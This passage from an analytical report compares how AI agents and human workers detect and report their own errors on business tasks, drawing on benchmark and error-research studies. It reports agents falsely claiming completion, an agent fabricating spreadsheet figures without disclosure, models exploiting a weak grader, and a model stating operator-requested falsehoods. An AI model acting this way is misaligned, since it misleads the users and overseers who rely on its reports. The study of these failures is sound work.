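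Wang, Wang and Wu modified the telecom and retail tasks of τ²-bench so that the agent had to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. A program determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation and inspecting the state of the simulated system. The agent's own tool calls had produced that state, so a wrong tag in the middle of a task usually means that the agent did not use evidence it had.

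In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage in at least 87% of cases before they acted and after the task was complete, but in only 5.8% to 11.5% of cases in between. When the five models that did worst in the middle of a task named the wrong stage there, they understated their progress in 82% to 90% of cases by naming a stage they had already passed. In the rest, they reported completion too early.

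Newer models have a different weakness, in that they often misreport the stage of a task after completing it. GPT-6 Astra named the right stage every time in the middle of a task, once the researchers removed some extra formatting around its tags, but in only 48.1% of cases after completion. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern, and all of the errors after completion named an earlier stage. The models may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved. For a business, this caution causes some delay but is much safer than claiming too early that the work is done.

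However, premature claims of completion can become common when an agent can't finish a task itself and is told that another system will. In a second test, Wang, Wang and Wu used scripted two-step tasks, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. They stopped the script after the first step, when the correct tag was "something changed but not finished". Across nine models, 6.2% of responses falsely reported completion. The researchers then withdrew the tool for the second step and added a field stating that another system would handle it. The rate of false completion reports increased in every model, reaching 64.4% overall.

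Part of the increase arose because the models gave a report more often, in 75.8% of responses instead of 30.7%. Their reports were also more likely to falsely announce completion, with about 20% doing so before the changes and 85% afterwards. The experiment changed two things at once, so the 58-point rise reflects their combined effect, but in a follow-up each change also raised false completion separately.

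A model may have used "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do, which was true. But the instructions defined the tag by the state of the task, so the report was still wrong. If an agent moves the meeting, marks the request as completed and relies on another system to send the notices, nobody may notice when that system fails to run.

Wang, Wang and Wu followed up 820 false reports of completion from six models by asking directly about the state of the task. The models answered "completed" again all 820 times. Even when the researchers first removed the tag that falsely reported completion from the conversation, no model answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time. When a model had only left out its tag, the same question produced the correct stage in 98.1% of 2,654 requests. Asking an agent whether it has finished is therefore far more likely to recover a missing report than to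 correct a false one.

### Rewarding a separate honest report

Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may encourage false reports. Claiming to have finished a hard or tedious task is much easier than finishing it, and during reinforcement learning, a grader that can't see everything the agent did may score a confident summary higher than one that admits a gap. The researchers note that OpenAI blamed such graders for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

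OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the reward for honesty from the reward for the work. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a second output, the confession. This has three parts:

1. a list of the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have satisfied
2. an assessment of whether the answer satisfied each of them
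3. any uncertainties or difficult judgements along the way

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained from the misconduct.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, then labelled an 11-word first sentence "(12)". In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement. A trace-based check would class the label as a false claim about work, but a reader could learn of the error from the confession without counting the words.

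OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not of violations. The model would have left one violation in ten unconfessed if it broke instructions in 44% of cases, and half of them if it did so in 8.8%. It also sometimes confessed to violations that never happened. OpenAI attributes most errors of both kinds to honest confusion.

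In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed in nearly all cases where it had not complied. Admitting the trick was apparently an easier way to earn the confession reward than inventing a convincing story.

Almost all the missed violations occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. So confessions work mainly on claims that the model can recognise as false. They would probably expose the invented comparison of supplier names in the Northgate example, but not the wrong posting if the agent still treated it as correct. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and did not test it on long business tasks in which the model must remember what it did hundreds of steps earlier.

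### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to the website Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases, Fable 5 in 4.6% and Opus 4.8 in 3.7%.

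Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 73.6% of the runs where its review was incomplete, or 39% of all its runs. In the coding test, the failures appear in the session that the model has to summarise, whereas describing a file review correctly requires an agent to identify the files it never opened, which are absent from its trace. A model can therefore accurately report visible problems and still give a false account of what it left out. Developers can also train more directly for a summary of failed tests, because the right answer is easy to define.

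The same card covers Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. According to the summary in *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. These habits produce false reports without any intent to mislead, because an agent that skips a check has no evidence that its guess is wrong.

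In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that, in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. However, it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and it more often followed an operator's instruction to say something it knew was false when it judged the harm to be low. An agent instructed to keep customers reassured may therefore tell them things it knows are false.

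Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers the newest Claude model, still includes advice on turns that end before the work is done and on writing final reports. The advice shows that developers using Fable 5.2 may encounter these problems, but not how often.

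### Models as judges of finished work

If an agent's report is unreliable, a business might have another model review the run and judge whether the task is complete. Advani tested this on 295 τ²-bench runs with five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Across five ways of prompting them, the best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Current models may judge better, but Advani did not test them.

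The judges gave too much weight to confident language. Advani compared their scores for false successes with their scores for failures the agent had admitted. All of these runs had failed, so a good judge would have rated them alike. But three of the judges scored the runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how likely a run was to be complete.

Confident language is only part of the explanation. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640, and removing everything the agent had written brought it to 0.605. When the prompt instead included the full task specification, Sonnet reached 0.632. The judges evidently had trouble working out from the tool results whether the agent had acted correctly, even when they had the full specification.

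A much simpler program detected false success better than the judges did. It counted words and two-word phrases in each run, gave more weight to those that were rare across runs, and learned from labelled examples which ones accompanied false success. On tasks absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Its advantage came from labelled examples of the same kind of work, which the judges were not given. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, one version's AUROC rose back to between 0.79 and 0.83.

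Hiding the 30 most predictive phrases in the closing messages lowered the program's AUROC by only 0.001, and it did almost as well without the messages. This suggests that the program wasn't simply detecting the phrases Advani used to label the runs.

Another of Advani's comparisons exaggerates the difference. If a business checks the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, the program finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The share of false successes in each test set follows from the published figures:

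$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} \times \text{precision}}{\text{detection rate}}.$$

For the program this gives $0.10 \times 0.50 / 0.72 \approx 7\%$, and for the judge $0.10 \times 0.58 / 0.13 \approx 45\%$. When 45% of runs are false successes, a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so comparing 0.83 with 0.64 is fairer. The judges' AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld is weak evidence against them, because all the runs in that test had failed and a judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time would have scored 0.5.

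Most of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied contained evidence against the error before the failure, so an independent judge would have had an opportunity to catch it. This is consistent with the poor results of model judges, because a judge can miss such evidence or be unable to tell it from the minor problems that successful runs also contain. The model that annotated the failed runs knew that all of them had failed and looked for the evidence, whereas Advani's judges had to decide whether anything was wrong at all, in a set where many confident closing messages were true.

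A judge's task is much easier when a program collects the relevant facts first. In OverclaimBench, a program listed which files the agent had and had not touched. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each report was misleading by comparing it with that list, so it didn't have to search the trace. For the Northgate job, a program could print the supplier's name on each payment beside the name on the matched invoice. A judge, or a simple text comparison, would then only need to find the row where the names differ.

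A program can also decide whether a task is finished, without asking the agent, if the system's records show it. Wang, Wang and Wu tested eight models on two-step tasks under different rules for stopping. Agents completed 40.8% of the tasks when the model's own status reports controlled the run, and 81.1% when a program read the state of the system and told the agent to continue until both steps were done. The program's prompts also authorised the agent to fill in missing details with default values. Without that wording, completion fell back to 40.8%, so much of the gain came from what the program told the agent to do next.

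## How well people find their own mistakes at work

People who match payments by hand also post some to the wrong supplier, and they don't always notice. Whether they notice depends largely on the kind of error and how they check their work.

### Slips, lapses and planning mistakes

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorted errors by the stage at which an action goes wrong. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, illustrate his categories with making coffee. A person who absent-mindedly pours milk into the machine instead of water has made a slip, because the plan was right but the action was not. Forgetting to make the coffee is a lapse, a failure of memory between planning and acting. A person who boils the water before putting it in the machine has made a mistake in Reason's sense, because they did exactly what they intended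 but the plan was wrong. (Everyday English uses "mistake" for all of these, so "planning mistake" is a clearer name for the last one.)

Two bookkeepers could make the Northgate error for different reasons and leave the same wrong entry in the ledger. One knows that the payment belongs to Northgate Supplies but clicks on Northgate Services, the next name in the list. This is a slip, and she will probably notice it as soon as she looks at the screen, because the name there isn't the one she meant. The other believes that the payment belongs to Northgate Services. This is a planning mistake, and he is less likely to notice it because the screen shows the name he expected.

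Blavier and colleagues explain that people detect an error by comparing what they did, or the result, with what they intended. People can notice a slip from the action itself because it differs from what they meant to do, as when a typist knows without looking at the screen that a finger hit the wrong key. A planning mistake is carried out as intended, so people can detect it only from its results, and only if they expected different ones. Lapses are also hard to detect, because a forgotten step often leaves nothing to look at.

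### Inspecting other people's work

People are much worse at finding errors in a finished document than at avoiding them while they work. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts people's accuracy at 95% to 99% when they calculate, write or fill in spreadsheet cells. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people who inspected spreadsheets found an average of 60% of the errors.

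Some errors are far harder to find than others. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes a study by Anderson (2004) in which 65 people, with an average of nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience, inspected a workbook containing 15 planted errors. They found 37% of the errors. The easiest was a formula that left out a variable, which 58% of participants found. Fewer than 10% found each of the three hardest, and only 2% found a year-2000 date problem.

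Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives rough detection rates for spreadsheet errors: 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for errors in the model as a whole, such as a cost the developer never included. An inspector can see a mistyped number on the page but must understand the business to realise that a cost is missing.

These figures may depend on which errors the researchers chose to plant, so Aurigemma and Panko tested people on errors that others had made naturally. Business students had built spreadsheets forecasting two years of income from a written description, and 44 of these spreadsheets contained 97 errors. Other students then inspected one spreadsheet each, without knowing whether it contained any errors. They found 56% of the errors, close to the average for planted ones. Planning mistakes made up 84% of all the errors,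 and the inspectors found only 48% of them, compared with 69% of the errors in carrying out a plan.

Software inspectors find more errors in groups than alone. Panko reported in a 2008 paper that a lone inspector finds 40% to 60% of the errors in code and a group finds 70% to 80%. His 2016 paper gives lower ranges of 20% to 40% for one person and 60% to 80% for a team. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but by either estimate a lone inspector misses at least 40% of the errors.

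Most of these people were looking for errors that someone else had made or planted, so their results are a reasonable benchmark for an agent that screens supplier invoices, but not for one that rechecks its own postings.

### Noticing one's own errors

In the classic studies of how people detect their own errors, participants thought aloud while solving statistics problems so that researchers could tell when they noticed something wrong. *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) found that people caught 25 of their 56 errors, or 45%. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reports that the 16 people in a later study (Allwood, 1984) caught 69% of their errors. They caught 87% of the errors in carrying out a method, which resemble slips, but 52% of the errors in choosing one.

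Alexander also describes a study by Rizzo and colleagues (1987), in which 16 people thought aloud while they searched a database. They made 1,277 errors and caught 86% of them. The researchers distinguished two kinds of planning mistake: applying a familiar rule where it doesn't fit, and reasoning wrongly about an unfamiliar problem. The table gives the share of each kind of error that people missed.

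| Task | Slips and lapses | Misapplied rules | Wrong reasoning about an unfamiliar problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics problems (Allwood) | 13% | 48% | – |
| Database tasks of varying complexity (Rizzo and colleagues) | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Repeated searches for items in the same record (Rizzo and colleagues) | 5% | 6% | 32% |

In the database tasks of varying complexity, people missed slips about as often as planning mistakes, so slips aren't always easier to catch. Rizzo and colleagues suggest that working out an unfamiliar plan takes up attention that people need to notice slips.

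The way people noticed their errors differed more clearly between types of error. In the same tasks, they spotted 72% of slips and lapses directly, but only 15% of errors in reasoning about unfamiliar problems. They caught another 57% of these reasoning errors because something about the result seemed odd. Allwood and Montgomery likewise found that people most often discovered their own errors when a calculation produced an extreme value. This suggests that people are likely to miss errors with ordinary-looking results, such as a €4,800 payment matched to the wrong €4,800 invoice.

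These were small studies, and thinking aloud may have made people more attentive than usual. Detection is harder to measure at work because researchers need some way to learn about errors that workers never noticed. *Error handling in office work with computers* (Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues, 1993) analysed 1,155 errors that observers recorded among 198 clerical employees in Germany. The employees spent about 10% of their computer time dealing with errors, and needed help, for example from colleagues or manuals, with just over 11% of them. These figures do not show how many errors the employees failed to notice.

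Diaries have a similar limitation, because people can't write down errors that nobody noticed. Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* analyses nearly 600 errors that people recorded in daily life. According to Alexander, Sellen's 75 participants needed another person to point out 15.6% of their errors. The share they missed was probably larger, since the diaries include only errors that someone noticed.

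A hospital study by Barker (1962), which Alexander also describes, avoided the problem by having an observer watch nurses give medication. The observer recorded 93 errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. More than a third were missed doses. The researchers estimated from these observations that about 51,000 errors occurred in a year, while staff reported 36. The nurses may have caught other errors before giving the drug, which the count would leave out. Even so, the study shows how badly a workplace can underestimate errors if it relies on the people who made them to report them.

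People can also fail to notice a wrong diagnosis for a long time, even as new evidence arrives. According to Blavier and colleagues, Woods (1984) found that operators easily detected errors in carrying out an action but needed an outsider to identify a wrong diagnosis. Operators can become fixed on one explanation and stop revising their view of the system. Alexander describes a similar finding by Van Eekhout (1981), in which 36 marine engineers in a simulated engine control room tended to act on evidence that supported their view without looking for evidence against it. The agents that ignored contradicting evidence in their own traces behaved similarly.

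Alexander's own study of commercial flights used incident reports that aviation staff submitted voluntarily in the United States. In the reports that showed who noticed the error, the person who made it noticed it in 24% of cases, air traffic controllers in 53% and the other crew member in 19%. These figures probably underestimate the share of their own errors that pilots notice, because an error that a pilot corrects at once rarely leads to an incident worth reporting.

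### Why one's own errors can be hard to see

People caught 69% and 86% of their own errors in the two larger thinking-aloud studies, and about 60% of other people's errors when inspecting spreadsheets. The higher figures include slips that people corrected moments after making them, whereas inspectors see only the errors left in the finished work, so the difference doesn't show that people are better at finding their own errors.

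People seem to correct many errors as they work. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, lists two studies that counted errors before experienced developers had a chance to correct them, and these found errors in 9.3% and 21% of formula cells. In most experiments that examined finished spreadsheets, between 1% and 6% of cells were wrong. The tasks differed, so the gap only roughly indicates how much people correct.

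A fairer comparison would have the same people check their own finished work and other people's. There is reason to expect them to do worse on their own work, because writers know what they meant and may read the intended word instead of the one on the page. Likewise, a bookkeeper who remembers why she chose a supplier may think an entry is correct when a colleague would notice that two names don't match.

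People can also feel as sure of a wrong answer as of a right one. In his 2016 paper, Panko uses a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. They feel as sure of this as of an easy sum they got right, so nothing prompts them to check. People may also judge their own reasoning more leniently than someone else's. Language models have a similar weakness, although the cause may be different.

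Overconfident people see less reason to check their work at all. In an experiment that Panko describes in his 2000 paper, students built a spreadsheet and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of them had made one. When the students were later asked to raise their hands if they thought they were among the 14% with no errors, well over half did. In his 2016 paper, Panko attributes this overconfidence to people remembering the errors they fixed but having no idea how many they missed. Catching an error can therefore make someone more confident in the rest of the work, although it may be a sign of more errors.

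### Checks that find more errors

A simple check for typing errors is to enter the data twice and let a computer compare the two versions. Panko's 2000 paper recommends this method, which was called verification in traditional data processing. Checking by eye can miss errors that look plausible. According to Panko's 2008 paper, proofreaders find about 85% to 95% of misspellings that aren't words, but only about 70% of those that form another word, such as "love" for "live". A mistyped amount is like the second kind, because it is still a valid number.

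Double entry works because a person is unlikely to make the same random slip twice. Suppose a typist gets 1% of entries wrong and the two attempts are independent. Both attempts will be wrong in only

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or 0.01% of cases. Even then, the computer will find a difference unless both attempts contain the same wrong value. But the method can't catch a planning mistake that the typist repeats. A bookkeeper who believes that the payment belongs to Northgate Services will choose that supplier both times.

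Reconciliation can catch slips and lapses by comparing the sum of the entries with a figure from another source, such as a bank statement. If a bookkeeper types €4,080 instead of €4,800, the total is €720 short. If she forgets to enter a payment, the total is short by the whole amount, so the check can reveal the lapse even though the ledger has no entry to inspect.

However, checking a total reveals only errors that change it, and the Northgate posting error did not change the total. The bookkeeper could find it by comparing each supplier's balance with that supplier's statement. Northgate Supplies' statement would show the €4,800 as received, while the ledger would still show its invoice as unpaid.

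Many spreadsheet users check for errors by looking over the results to see whether they seem reasonable. In his 2000 paper, Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", after a popular but ineffective remedy for colds. He recommends it because it takes little effort, but warns against stopping there, because people who find a few errors conclude that they are good at finding them, and people who find none conclude that the spreadsheet is correct.

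Routine checks can help with lapses in particular, because they don't depend on anyone suspecting a problem. In Alexander's study, flight crews found 47% of the lapses they caught themselves through routine checks, counting only lapses where the report showed how they noticed. In Allwood's study of statistics problems, people's unprompted checks uncovered 2% of execution errors and 5% of errors in choosing a method. One possible reason is that flight crews check particular settings at set points in a flight, while Allwood's participants had to decide for themselves what to check and when.

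Telling people to check their work isn't enough to make them check it well. Allwood and Montgomery told participants to check each step of a solution before going on. The instruction eliminated nine errors, but people tended to follow it mechanically. A bookkeeper would probably gain more from being told to compare the full supplier name on the payment with the name on the invoice than from being told to be careful.

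A second person can bring the distance that the author of the work lacks. In an experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet, while teams of three found 83%. If all errors were equally hard to find and each person searched independently, a team of three would have found

$$1 - (1 - 0.63)^3 \approx 0.95,$$

or 95%. Teams fall short of this partly because some errors are hard for everyone. If each person has only a 10% chance of noticing a particular error, three people together have a 27% chance. Even so, Panko reports that teams improved most on the errors that were hardest to find.

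An outsider may be especially useful for catching planning mistakes. Blavier and colleagues cite a study by Doireau and colleagues (1997) in which observers detected other people's planning mistakes more easily than their slips. They detected errors more easily when they were experts in the field and present when the error occurred. The observers didn't share the intention behind the action, so they were more likely to notice a bad plan. A colleague who checks the Northgate posting should therefore start from the invoice, because the bookkeeper's explanation could lead the colleague to the same conclusion.

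The second person also needs to understand the work and have enough time. Formal software inspections begin with a meeting at which the team goes through the code line by line to learn what each part is for. Panko's 2016 paper recommends that inspectors work for no more than about an hour at a time and cover about 100 lines per hour, because they find far fewer errors if they work longer or faster. (People who review an AI system's work face the same limits, along with some of their own.)

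A delay before checking might also help if it made the work less familiar, but none of these experiments measured its effect. Delay has a drawback in business tasks, since a payment may leave the bank before anyone rechecks it.

Checking software can find some errors that people overlook. In Anderson's study, 11 tools found an average of 27% of the planted errors, compared with 37% for people. But the tools did much better than people at finding a number stored as text, which they caught 82% of the time, compared with 15% for people. People found 32% of the typing errors in the data, but the tools found none.

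The tools may do much worse on errors that arise naturally. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run two of them on the spreadsheets with 97 natural errors. That gave 970 chances to flag an error, but the students judged only five of the resulting flags useful. Most of the errors were planning mistakes, which can leave a formula that looks normal. The study didn't test the tools' maps of how cells connect. In Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), such maps accounted for 43% of the errors found in 50 business spreadsheets, although nobody knows how many that inspection missed.

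Software companies don't expect any one check to find every error, so they check repeatedly. According to Aurigemma and Panko, they typically spend 30–40% of their development effort on testing and inspection, which reduces the share of lines with errors from 2–5% to 0.1–0.2% by release. Spreadsheet developers start with a similar error rate but rarely test as thoroughly, and the rate is almost as high in the finished spreadsheets. Inspectors who spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets in business use found errors in 94% of them.

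## Agents and workers compared on business tasks

A business considering an agent for payment matching needs to know whether the agent would leave more errors behind than its current bookkeeper. Comparing results from separate studies of agents and people can't answer this, because the share of errors caught depends heavily on the task and the kind of error.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would meet four conditions:

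1. Agents and people do the same task.
2. They deal with their own natural errors, not with errors that a researcher planted.
3. They have the same tools and the same amount of time.
4. Researchers count separately the errors that each side makes, notices, repairs and reports.

Errors made and errors repaired are worth counting separately because the same final result can hide different abilities. Suppose a bookkeeper makes five errors in a batch of payments and repairs four, while an agent makes two and repairs one. Both leave one error in the ledger. If each makes ten more errors on a messier batch and repairs the same share as before, the bookkeeper leaves three errors and the agent leaves six.

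No published study seems to meet all four conditions. Separate counts are especially hard to get for people, who don't leave a trace of their reasoning as agents do. Researchers would have to record workers' screens or ask them to think aloud.

The closest thing to separate counts comes from a physics laboratory. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 50 hours of experiments in which one scientist directed a team of agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An auditing agent then went through all the messages and, for each correction, looked for the wrong claim, the message in which a participant first caught the problem, and the message that reported the fix. Depending on the experiment, 59% to 68% of corrections involved more than one participant, so people or agents often needed help to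 correct an error.

This audit can't give a detection rate, because the messages show only the errors that someone caught. The scientist and the agents also had different jobs, so they had different opportunities to make mistakes.

### Whether people recover better

The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, says in its summary of *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks* (2025) that agents don't know when they have gone wrong, while people make similar mistakes but "excel at recovering from them". The evidence for the claim about agents comes from online games, mainly Wordle, in which a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and coloured tiles show which letters are right.

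In the paper, Perez-Cruz and Shin had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet play by controlling a mouse and keyboard. The agent recovered from many small slips, clicking again when it missed a button and working out which settings to accept first when a banner blocked the page. But it didn't delete invalid words. In one game, it typed MASH without first clearing WALK, which left WALKM on the board. It then proposed three more words, none of which the game registered, and announced that it had won with the last one, HAPPY.

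Of 63 games, the agent solved 17, falsely claimed to have solved 42 and admitted failing four. It therefore claimed success in 91% of the games it failed.

Part of the problem was operating and reading the web page. When the same model only had to suggest words and received a picture of the board after each guess, it solved 34 games and falsely claimed victory in 16. Under the same conditions, OpenAI's o1 solved 50 and falsely claimed victory in five. In seven of its 13 failures, o1 detected a contradiction but attributed it to incorrect feedback, when it had actually misread the colours and never rechecked them.

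Perez-Cruz and Shin did not test people on the same games, so their claim about human recovery is an assumption. It is more plausible for slips, such as typing a wrong letter, than for planning mistakes. The models are also old, so the result is weak evidence of how well agents recover in late 2026.

### The same jobs done by freelancers and agents

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave people and agents the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A program checked the results at several points in each task. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the workers'.

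One task was to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which the workers found trivial. An agent that couldn't extract the data made up plausible numbers and delivered a finished spreadsheet. It didn't mention the fabrication, even in its recorded reasoning. In another task, an agent had trouble reading the company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. Those reports were public, but with a company's private files, the agent could easily have used the wrong data.

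The agent produced a correct spreadsheet from the bills after the researchers described how workers did the task, opening the bills one at a time and then combining the data. Its first failure was therefore partly due to a poor choice of method. If it had reported the difficulty, someone could have suggested a better method. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that agents rarely said when they had departed from the instructions.

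Most of the agents checked their output, typically by opening a file they had just created to confirm that it existed or to look at its contents. This kind of check wouldn't reveal that the bills in a spreadsheet were invented. Skilled workers also checked intermediate results, especially when a program had produced them. Unlike the agents, they often reread the instructions during a long task. The researchers suggest that people do this because they can't remember every detail, but it also gives them another chance to notice a misunderstanding.

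Agents and workers didn't have the same tools. Workers could use any software they liked, and 24.5% of their workflows involved AI, so the study partly compares agents with workers who had help from AI. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time than workers. Workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.

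Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded every worker's screen and every agent's actions, which gave them most of the data needed for a fair comparison. They used the recordings to compare success, speed and ways of working, but did not count how many errors each group noticed and corrected.

### Finding and calculating figures

Newer agents have done better than people on some office tasks. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi et al., 2026) tested three people and three agents on 30 questions about US Treasury bulletins, an archive of 89,000 pages. A typical question requires finding figures in old tables and calculating something from them, such as the trend in income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows average accuracy and time per question.

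| Material | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| The exact pages needed | 51.1% in 19.2 minutes | 71.1% in 5.3 minutes |
| The whole archive | 34.6% in 31.4 minutes | 50.0% in 15.4 minutes |
| The whole archive, converted to structured text | Not tested | 56.7% in 3.5 minutes |

People and agents made different mistakes. People most often picked a figure that closely resembled the right one, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt. They also gave answers in the wrong units and made typing errors, such as 0.8525 for 0.88525. The agents never made such typing errors because they passed numbers from one step to the next by program, so a check for mistyped numbers would help mainly with people's work. The agents had more trouble than people reading the scanned pages, and sometimes refused to answer because of content rules.

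The people had helped write other questions for the same test, so they knew the material. But they searched the archive through a public website, while the agents could run code. The comparison used only 30 questions, so each one changes a person's or agent's score by more than three percentage points.

People did better than agents in *AGORA* (2026), a test of questions about collections of workplace documents. Graduate researchers answered 33 of 40 questions correctly, while the strongest model answered 24 using the same text search. The questions require moving between files and reconciling the information in them, but only simple arithmetic, so agents' advantage in calculation probably mattered less than it did with the Treasury bulletins.

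In a third test, people and an agent tied. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) gave both the same search tool and 500 questions about 800 documents. The people and the agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, each answered 82.2% correctly, but 54 questions were answered correctly only by the people and 53 only by the agent. At least one side was right on about 93% of the questions, but a business could reach that figure only if it knew which answer to trust whenever the two disagreed.

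In this study, people quickly changed their approach when a search failed, while agents often tried a slightly reworded version of the same search. Agents also put more of their effort into questions they eventually got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro still caught up with the people because it could search many times. After one search, it would have answered only about 12% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% for the people.

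People can also score low. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), which tests long tasks in office software, people scored higher on average than the models but got zero on 29% of their tasks. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), people with ordinary office skills answered 78.6% of questions about Word documents correctly, but 45.9% of questions about Excel files. An agent that is wrong half the time may therefore be no worse than the person it would replace, at least on unfamiliar spreadsheets.

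### Searching for errors that someone else made

Models have had mixed results finding errors in finished spreadsheets. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models a simple profit-and-loss sheet for a computer chip factory, with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 and GPT-4.5 found 11, but GPT-4o mini found only two. On average, the models found about eight, or 67%.

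People who inspect spreadsheets find about 60% of the errors on average, and 14 of the 20 models did better. But Thorne tested no people on this sheet, and he describes some of the errors as obvious. He also scored only the errors found, so the result doesn't show how many correct cells a model would have wrongly flagged.

The stronger models usually found wrong formulas, but many models missed a unit price typed as 50 instead of 500 and misspellings such as "Decemeber". People generally find such typing errors much more easily than wrong formulas. If current models still have this weakness, a person and a model checking the same sheet would each catch errors that the other misses.

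In Thorne's second test, models received formulas for classifying triangles that contained four planted errors. They could earn one point for detecting each error and another for fixing it. The best score was three out of eight. Several models replaced a faulty formula with one that worked but never said that the original was wrong. None detected or fixed the errors in the two formulas that returned the wrong side of the triangle.

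Later tests don't settle how current models compare with people. On the debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, models did relatively well on wrong signs, but even the best barely exceeded 20% on formula-level failures. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), machine-learning researchers looked for 36 planted errors in a paper written by an agent. The experiment tested whether an auditing agent helps people find more errors, so it doesn't compare people with agents working alone.

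### The errors that the strongest agents still make

The best evidence about recent agents' natural errors comes from MBABench-2.0, which Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. Agents had to build 101 financial workbooks from scratch, such as company valuations and debt schedules. The longest task would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The researchers tested 20 combinations of models and harnesses, with models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

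To pass a task, an agent had to answer every question in the workbook correctly and meet nearly all applicable quality standards, such as stating units. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16% of tasks. Judged on answers alone, the most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of tasks of at least medium difficulty and 45% of hard tasks.

Poeltl and colleagues identified the main cause of every workbook with wrong answers.

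| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line stood unused |
| Technical failure or incomplete delivery | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Faulty implementation | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
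| Missing sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

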